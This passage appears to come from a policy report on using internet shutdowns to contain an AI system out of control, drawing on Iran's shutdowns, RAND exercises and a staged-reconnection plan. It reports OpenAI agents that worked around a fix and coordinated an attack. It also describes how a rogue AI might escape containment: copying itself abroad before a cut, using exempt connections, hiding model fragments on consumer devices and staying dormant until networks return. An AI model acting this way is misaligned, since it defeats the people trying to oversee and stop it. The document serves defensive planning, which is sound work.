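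A government that has prepared can therefore cut most of a country's traffic in half an hour, far faster than Iran managed in 2019. In the quarantine simulation described earlier, defenders had two hours to filter out a worm like Code Red but only about two minutes for one like Slammer. Iran's half-hour shutdown would have been fast enough to keep most of a Code Red outbreak from crossing the border, but not a Slammer outbreak. There were also warning signs, since certain kinds of web traffic had been declining since 31 December and the IPv6 routes disappeared more than four hours before most of the traffic. An AI system that followed public measurements could have noticed both and sent copies of itself abroad before the shutdown.

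The January cut also severely limited communications inside Iran, according to Capacity (2026). Apart from brief returns, traffic stayed near zero until 27 January. Cloudflare (2026) recorded a second shutdown from 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Traffic fell to well under 1 percent of its earlier level. *Iran's international internet traffic remains near zero despite slight uptick* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that it was still only 2 or 3 percent of normal in mid-April. Routes in the older IPv4 addressing system stayed up during both shutdowns, so Cloudflare concludes that Iran again relied on other methods, such as filtering.

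The government let some users reach the internet outside the country. It gave selected people "White SIM cards" that bypassed the filters and sold a service called Internet Pro to approved customers. Others tried satellites, although an Iranian official said the state had disabled Starlink satellite terminals in January, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*. A telecommunications expert quoted in UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026) described jamming, false GPS signals, drone searches and raids on sellers. False GPS signals would be a dangerous way to contain an AI because they could also mislead nearby equipment that takes its time from satellites, such as power grid sensors.

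### What it cost, and how service returned

According to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026), the government acknowledged that the second shutdown was directly costing the economy tens of millions of dollars a day. It also acknowledged that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks of it. Even at $20 million a day, the 88 days would have cost nearly $1.8 billion. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* (2026) puts the cost of the January shutdown at 5 trillion rials a day. None of these figures reliably separates the cost of the shutdowns from that of the unrest or the war.

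In a survey the government published in May, 47.5 percent of respondents reported harm to businesses or lost income, and 36.1 percent reported disruption to education. About 16 percent said the restrictions had not noticeably affected their lives.

Service began to return on 26 May. On the first day, traffic peaked at 40 percent of the highest level Cloudflare had seen in 2026, and 91.6 percent of web requests came from Tehran. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that fixed lines recovered about four hours before mobile networks. It also reports that Google's text-message codes stopped working for people in Iran, so many who had been offline for three months could not log back in to their accounts.

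Measurements of the recovery differed widely. Some monitoring services reported that network capacity was back to 86 percent of its earlier level, while the analytics company Kentik found that traffic had reached only about 60 percent by 28 May. Many devices could connect but exchanged little data. Defenders restoring a network after an AI incident could similarly overestimate the recovery if they counted the machines online without checking what those machines could do.

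The head of the state infrastructure company blamed the length of the outage and asked for several days' patience. Filterwatch blames deliberate restrictions, pointing to added delays, tampering with DNS and limits on certain kinds of traffic. Later figures fit Filterwatch's explanation better. Ohlsen reports that traffic rose to as much as 90 percent of its level before the shutdown and then fell back to about 59 percent, and Filterwatch (2026) found that traffic was still below its early January level a month after the reopening. A backlog of repairs should have shrunk over that time. Some of the missing traffic may have belonged to businesses that had closed or people who had switched to domestic services.

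### Slower copying, but messages still get through

Iran's experience is a reason to doubt that a partial shutdown would contain an AI. Copies already inside the border would keep running, and a small amount of traffic would still cross it. Defenders would also lose much of their ability to find the copies. For example, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing a rogue AI to its hardware through its internet address, which would be much harder if observers could no longer see its traffic.

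The main reply is that an incomplete shutdown can still slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to work together. How much it slows them depends on what the copies have to send. Suppose an AI has a connection abroad that carries a billion bits a second, its model takes up one terabyte (8 trillion bits), and a partial shutdown reduces the connection to 1 percent of its normal speed.

| What the AI sends | Before the shutdown | At 1 percent of normal speed |
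|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model | about 2 hours 13 minutes | about 9 days |
| 20-gigabyte model | under 3 minutes | about 4 hours 27 minutes |
| One-kilobyte message | less than a thousandth of a second | about a thousandth of a second |

The times in the table leave out the ordinary delay on long-distance connections. On these assumptions, the shutdown would give defenders more than a week before a large model could copy itself abroad. A small model, perhaps like the one in Guan and colleagues' prototype worm, could still copy itself several times a day. Messages would be almost unaffected, just as many Iranians could still exchange text when little else worked. OpenAI's agents organised much of their attack in July 2026 through messages and small files, so a shutdown that cut traffic by 99 percent might barely have hindered them unless it also closed the channels they used.

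The example assumes that the shutdown slows every connection equally. In practice, a filter could block an AI's connection completely or miss it. An AI with access to a White SIM card or an approved business connection might keep its full speed. Copying would continue as before within one data centre, and within a country if its domestic network stayed up.

Where the copies are running also affects how useful the delay would be. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. Cutting connections to keep a large model inside those data centres could therefore give officials time to turn off the right machines. Barnett and colleagues aren't sure that it is technically possible to shut down an AI that has spread widely across personal computers. A week's delay would then help only if defenders had a way to find and clean those computers.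 Barnett and colleagues also propose measures that would leave the internet running, including stricter identity checks by cloud providers and financial services to make it harder for an AI to obtain computers and money.

### Security as a justification for shutdowns

Iranian officials justified the June 2025 internet blackout as protection from cyberattacks. BTW Media (2025) reports that the blackout followed attacks on banks and on the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex. According to the Internet Society, unnamed officials also told the New York Times that they wanted to disrupt covert Israeli operations. An analyst quoted by WHMI (2026) accepted that the blackout was partly defensive and noted that Israel had also restricted parts of its own network.

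Critics argue that Iran's government used security as a pretext for controlling information. Miaan Group says the shutdown suppressed reports of human rights abuses and pushed people onto domestic platforms with weaker security and privacy. In May 2026 Iran's communications minister said that about 500 communications sites had been attacked during the war. Filterwatch takes this to mean cyberattacks and asks how they could have continued if the shutdown was protecting the country. But the minister may have been referring at least partly to physical attacks on communications equipment. Even if he meant cyberattacks, there might have been more without the shutdown.

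Other evidence is more damaging to the official explanation. The January 2026 shutdown coincided with mass protests and kept Iranians from sharing information about the crackdown with the rest of the world. Iran also had a narrower defence available. Filterwatch (2024) reports that on 1 October 2024 Iran limited access to its banking network to users inside the country, which reduced the banks' exposure to attackers abroad without disconnecting everyone else. Selected users could also bypass the filters, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping attackers out, since an attacker could compromise those users' devices too.

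The long isolation may have weakened Iran's defences. The analyst quoted by WHMI said that Iran's systems were outdated and lacked security tools because of its internet restrictions, and trade embargoes encouraged the use of pirated software with hidden flaws. The June 2025 cut probably had some defensive purpose. The case for the two shutdowns in 2026 is much weaker, especially the one in January.

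Governments can also come to use national shutdowns routinely, even for minor reasons. Sudan shut down its internet ten times between 13 and 23 April 2026 to stop students cheating in exams, for about three and a half hours each time, according to Ohlsen. Iraq did the same three times in June, for about 90 minutes. These shutdowns ended on schedule, which suggests that a short, planned shutdown need not lead to a slow recovery. Iran kept deliberately slowing connections after May, and a government spokesperson again cited cyberattacks as the reason.

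### Who may order a shutdown, and who may end it

In the United States, the main legal power for a shutdown is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The president may close facilities for wire communication, which could include internet cables and exchanges, only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. The power over wires expires six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner.

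Congress wrote these rules long before the internet existed, and how far they apply to it is unsettled. An AI that escaped from an American company by accident would probably count as a national emergency but might not count as a threat of war, so the president could have clearer authority over mobile masts than over cables, which matter more. The section also covers only facilities within US jurisdiction, so it would not give the US government control of the foreign Tier 1 providers that Vermeer's routing option requires.

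Standard Operating Procedure 303, which the federal government adopted in 2006 after the London bombings of 2005, applies only to mobile networks. It is meant partly to stop people from setting off bombs by phone. State homeland security officials or the federal Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown in one place, such as a tunnel, or across a whole metropolitan area. A federal coordinating centre questions the requester to check that the request is genuine and necessary, then notifies the mobile companies. It uses a similar process to restore service. The public version of the procedure is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't fully judge its safeguards.

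British ministers have two general powers that might apply. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's network or service to protect public safety, public health or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows temporary emergency regulations when existing law would be too slow or might not be enough. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones, but they would have to justify a long shutdown each time.

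Iran had no such settled way to end its shutdown, according to Filterwatch. On 12 May 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee on internet policy. It voted nine to two on 25 May to restore access, and reconnection began the next day. Within hours, an administrative court ordered the committee to suspend its work while the court considered whether the president had the authority to create it. A legal expert argued on state television that only the Supreme Leader could allow full restoration, and the Revolutionary Guards opposed reopening because of "persistent security threats", according to VOA. The government continued reconnecting the country anyway.

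## Response plans for an AI system out of control

Officials with the legal power to order a shutdown would still have to choose what to shut down, perhaps within hours and before anyone knew who was behind the attack. RAND rehearsed that choice four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes what the participants wanted to do and what they lacked. Several researchers have also written plans for AI systems outside human control, including Gruetzemacher, whose May 2026 framework covers both disconnecting and reconnecting networks.

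### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Each exercise lasted two hours. Its 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

In the first turn, the participants learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through digital systems around the world and had started taking over factories, and they did not communicate with anyone.

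The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could have ruled out the cooperation that players wanted in the second week.

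Players named some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### What the players asked for

In all four runs, players wanted to take vulnerable systems offline but did not know which ones. They asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug, with the most vulnerable first. Without one, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors. These sectors are whole industries, such as energy and health care, so they are too broad to help in choosing between two power companies.

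The players also doubted that the government could shut down every robot, vehicle and control system at once, and asked for ways to stop only the riskiest. This would require an inventory of the machines in use and cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. If a government can remotely stop every delivery robot in a city, so can an attacker who gains access to the same system.

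Smith and colleagues note that the government has limited means of monitoring an AI agent's behaviour and would depend on the private companies that own and operate the affected networks for much of its information. That is a reason to ask these companies for logs before ordering a disconnection, because they can't easily send them once they are offline.

Players wanted to capture and study copies of the AI, partly to learn what it was trying to do and whether anyone could communicate with it. This conflicts with unplugging machines, because switching off a computer erases its working memory. If the threat is slow enough, responders can save the memory and record some network traffic before they isolate the machine.

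In one run, players pointed out that agents on this scale would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to reach companies and allies. Players in every run wanted a channel to China, set up in advance, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted to attack the AI, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

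The exercises did not test whether a shutdown would work. Nobody simulated a network or calculated how far the agents would have spread after a cut, and RAND had written the second turn before the players made their choices in the first. The players' requests are evidence of what officials would look for in a crisis, but most of the players were analysts. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run.

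### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents from accidental ones. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, control fails because of how systems interact, for example when many AI agents compete for the same resources faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems from each other should end an accidental incident, but an adversarial AI will look for another way to stay connected.

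He therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials deliberately authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

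| Class | Escalation against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve an action |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, segmentation of national networks, limits on computing |
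| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of shared infrastructure |

Class 0 goes up to the disruption of a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from there to Class 1, because an AI that has got beyond one data centre has probably reached many. He generally advises against automatic breakers for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

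Responders may not know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell. The July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents, for example, is hard to classify. The agents had been given impossible tasks, which suggests an accident of test design, but they worked around OpenAI's first fix as an adversary would.

Automatic cut-offs can also spread a failure, as they did among power plants in the Iberian blackout. If a breaker disconnects a data centre, its work may move to other data centres and overload them. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. This is sensible for a laboratory running dangerous tests, but an attacker could easily take a hospital offline by tampering with its breaker.

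### When the damage justifies the cut

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of measures once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would do. Suppose a network shutdown costs €10 billion and stops all further harm when it takes effect. If officials wait until the AI has done €10 billion of damage before shutting down the network, the total cost is €20 billion, twice that of an immediate shutdown. If the incident ends before then, they avoid a needless shutdown. In this example, they therefore never pay more than double what they would have paid with perfect hindsight.

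The guarantee depends on being able to shut down the network immediately. Suppose total damage doubles every day and a shutdown takes two days to arrange. If officials give the order when damage reaches €10 billion, it will reach €40 billion before the shutdown takes effect, and the €10 billion cost of the shutdown brings the total to €50 billion. Waiting is also a poor policy if most of the harm would come in a single event, such as the collapse of a power grid. In these cases officials would do better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm still to come, as the rule at the start of the report does, although future harm is much harder to estimate than past damage.

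Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that preparations have been made to keep people supplied with food, medicine and power. He also hopes that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI system from trying to seize control. Stockpiling food would be worthwhile even if this more speculative claim is wrong, since the stocks would also help in a blackout.

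A more serious weakness is that Gruetzemacher leaves out detection (noticing an incident) and verification (confirming what it is and whether it has ended). He writes that the response should still work when both are poor. This is believable for a small automatic breaker that trips when traffic exceeds a limit, since it doesn't need to identify an AI. But he also requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, which he admits officials may not get quickly, and he wants every step against an adversary to stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. With poor verification, they would struggle to justify the most drastic step or to end any of the others. The shutdown would make this worse by cutting off the logs and measurements they need.

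### What officials must know before they cut

The most demanding requirement in Gruetzemacher's plan is that the adversary must depend on computers and networks that the authorities can reach, because Class 1 measures do not work otherwise. He warns that a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices, where shutting down data centres would not stop it. Officials would therefore need to know roughly where the AI was running as well as what it was doing.

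According to Gruetzemacher, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025) stresses the readiness of organisations and coordination between them. For a shutdown, this means knowing who owns each network, who may order it closed and how to reach them. The HSE and Rogers both lost hours to problems of this kind, so this preparation is a good place to start, but officials would also need a way to judge whether a shutdown was justified.

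*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, grades incidents by how bad their consequences are (severity) and how long they last (persistence). Both matter when deciding how much of a network to disconnect. But persistence is hard to judge in the first hours, when an agent that someone will stop that day may look the same as one that nobody can stop. The playbook is more useful before an incident, when organisations can follow its advice to limit where they use an AI system, what tools it can reach and what it may do without approval. These limits would also reduce how much they had to disconnect later.

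A scale of warning levels, such as the one proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, could let officials act before they are certain. They might ask network owners to save their logs and bring in staff at a low level, and isolate a few data centres at a higher one. They would need to agree in advance on the evidence for each level and decide who could lower it, or a warning might stay in force long after its cause had gone.

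SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large AI models, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models promptly. When doing so, they would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The duty to consider disruption made sense because hospitals or power companies that rely on a model can lose services when it is shut down, even if their networks stay up. To weigh that risk, a developer would have needed to know which customers used its model for essential work. The shutdown would have covered only models under the developer's control, so it would not have stopped copies on someone else's machines.

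### The US outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures in the United States in November 2026 showed how ordinary faults can be mistaken for an attack. The table lists the causes the operators gave, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), except for air traffic control, where it lists the later finding.

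| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email and Teams | A hidden software defect dating from July |
| 13 November | Air traffic control | Faulty installation of network equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

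On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that someone in the technology industry had blamed recent outages on "SI", short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mullin said this made sense to him, according to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*. His theory was that AI tools were repairing code faster than older systems could handle, and that each repair set off further changes. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he also called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack.

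The best-investigated failure was triggered by an equipment installation, according to preliminary findings that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress on 1 December. A technician tried to install a new device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. He returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. The device then flooded a backup copper line with messages. According to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, the flood overwhelmed the older routers that carry radar and radio signals.

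The parties still disagree about who was to blame. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, says the device worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA was still evaluating the analysis when Bedford testified. None of these explanations involves an AI system, and Bedford had said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related."

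AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations must rush out many fixes at once. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* cites experts who blamed most of the failures on such fixes. The published causes only weakly support this. The air traffic work was meant to replace a copper line that was due to close, and Apple did not say what its update was for.

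People had reason to doubt the early reassurances. Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how companies could rule out a cyberattack when they did not know the cause. The FAA took 18 days to publish even its preliminary finding. Officials who suspected a fast-spreading AI would have had to decide how to respond long before then, based mostly on the fact that nobody had found signs of an attack.

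The Microsoft failure would have been especially confusing because, on a map of failing machines, it could have looked like a worm. Some servers stopped responding, so traffic moved to others and overwhelmed them, until more than 80 percent of the company's gateway servers had failed.

If officials had concluded on 16 November that a rogue AI was responsible and cut the country's networks, engineers would have found it harder to read error logs and send corrections. The shutdown would have added a much larger outage to the existing ones without repairing a faulty fibre line or a bank's software. The actual outages were enough to make some people stock up on food, water and batteries, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Week.

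False alarms matter because real emergencies of this kind are rare. Imagine that an AI incident serious enough to justify a national shutdown happens once in ten years, and that ordinary faults produce a convincing imitation four times a year. Over ten years there would be 40 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

1 / 41 ≈ 2.4 percent

In a hypothetical case where a shutdown costs €10 billion, ordering one on the alarm alone makes sense only if it would avert more than €410 billion of harm in a real incident. The example shows why officials need evidence that separates an attack from a fault, such as the same unknown program on machines in several failing networks.

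Operators need much less evidence to disconnect a small part of a network. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* describes how L3Harris stabilised the air traffic network by blocking two sites, the one in El Dorado and another in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA also switched off one function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Staff chose the two sites because their data was inconsistent, and did not have to know whether the cause was a bad installation, an intruder or an AI. If they had picked the wrong sites, they could have reconnected them and tried others.

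The failure still led the FAA to stop most departures across the country for about five hours, because controllers were losing radar and radio signals at 17 of 22 regional centres. The Straits Times reports disruption to more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. The FAA shut down flights rather than a network, but its exemptions for critical life-saving, police and military flights show the value of deciding on exceptions beforehand.

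### Reconnecting a thousand segments

Gruetzemacher wants responders to eradicate a hostile AI before they lift the measures that contain it. He describes how one might survive by splitting its model among many consumer devices before the shutdown and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that officials were restoring the networks, the program would reassemble and restart the model, which would retain the lessons of its first attempt. He concedes that a model scattered in this way might be extremely slow. Even so, a search that finds no running copies would not prove that the threat was gone.

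Near-certainty about each part of a network can leave a lot of doubt about the whole. Suppose responders have divided a network into 1,000 segments and checked each one. They are 99.9 percent certain that any given segment is clean, and the chance of a mistake in one is independent of the others. The chance that all 1,000 are clean is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 percent. On average, one infected segment has slipped through. To be 99 percent certain that the whole network was clean, responders would need to be about 99.999 percent certain of each segment, which is hard to imagine against a program designed to hide.

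The 37 percent figure depends on the strong assumption that errors in different segments are independent. If responders use the same scanner everywhere and it can't recognise a dormant copy, it will make the same error in many segments. The chance that every segment is clean could then be higher than 37 percent, but any missed copies would probably be in many segments. Checking some segments with different tools and teams would make a shared error easier to find.

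Waiting for certainty would mean staying offline indefinitely. Gruetzemacher mentions this option, along with replacing the affected computers and network equipment, but thinks governments are unlikely to choose it unless the damage is enormous. The alternative is to reconnect in stages and watch what happens.

| Stage | Segments added | Chance that all the added segments are clean |
|---|---|---|
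| 1 | 10 | 99 percent |
| 2 | 90 | 91 percent |
| 3 | 900 | 41 percent |

Multiplying the three chances gives 37 percent again, so reconnecting in stages doesn't by itself make the network more likely to be clean. But if an infected segment is among the first ten, it can reach only nine others, and staff can disconnect those ten without disturbing anyone else. They can also find out why their check missed it and recheck the other 990 before continuing. If they had reconnected everything at once, the hidden copy could have reached 999 other segments while staff tried to watch them all.

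This works only if monitoring sensors and separate log storage are running before the first segment rejoins the network, and if each pause is long enough to detect a surviving copy. For a worm that doubles every hour, a day is enough. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting machines in a "safe mode" with limited functions while staff run diagnostics.

An AI could avoid detection during the early stages of reconnection by doing nothing until the last one. Responders might try to provoke it into acting earlier by sending an isolated segment false signals that the whole network was back, although a capable system might notice the deception. They could also keep the boundaries between segments in place after the last stage, so any segment could be quickly isolated again.

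Two days of observation after each of the first two stages delay reconnection for most of the network by four days. Hospitals would want to rejoin early, but the first ten segments are a test of whether the checks worked, so they should belong to organisations that can cope with going offline again. Hospitals could join in the second stage, after the first two days of observation.
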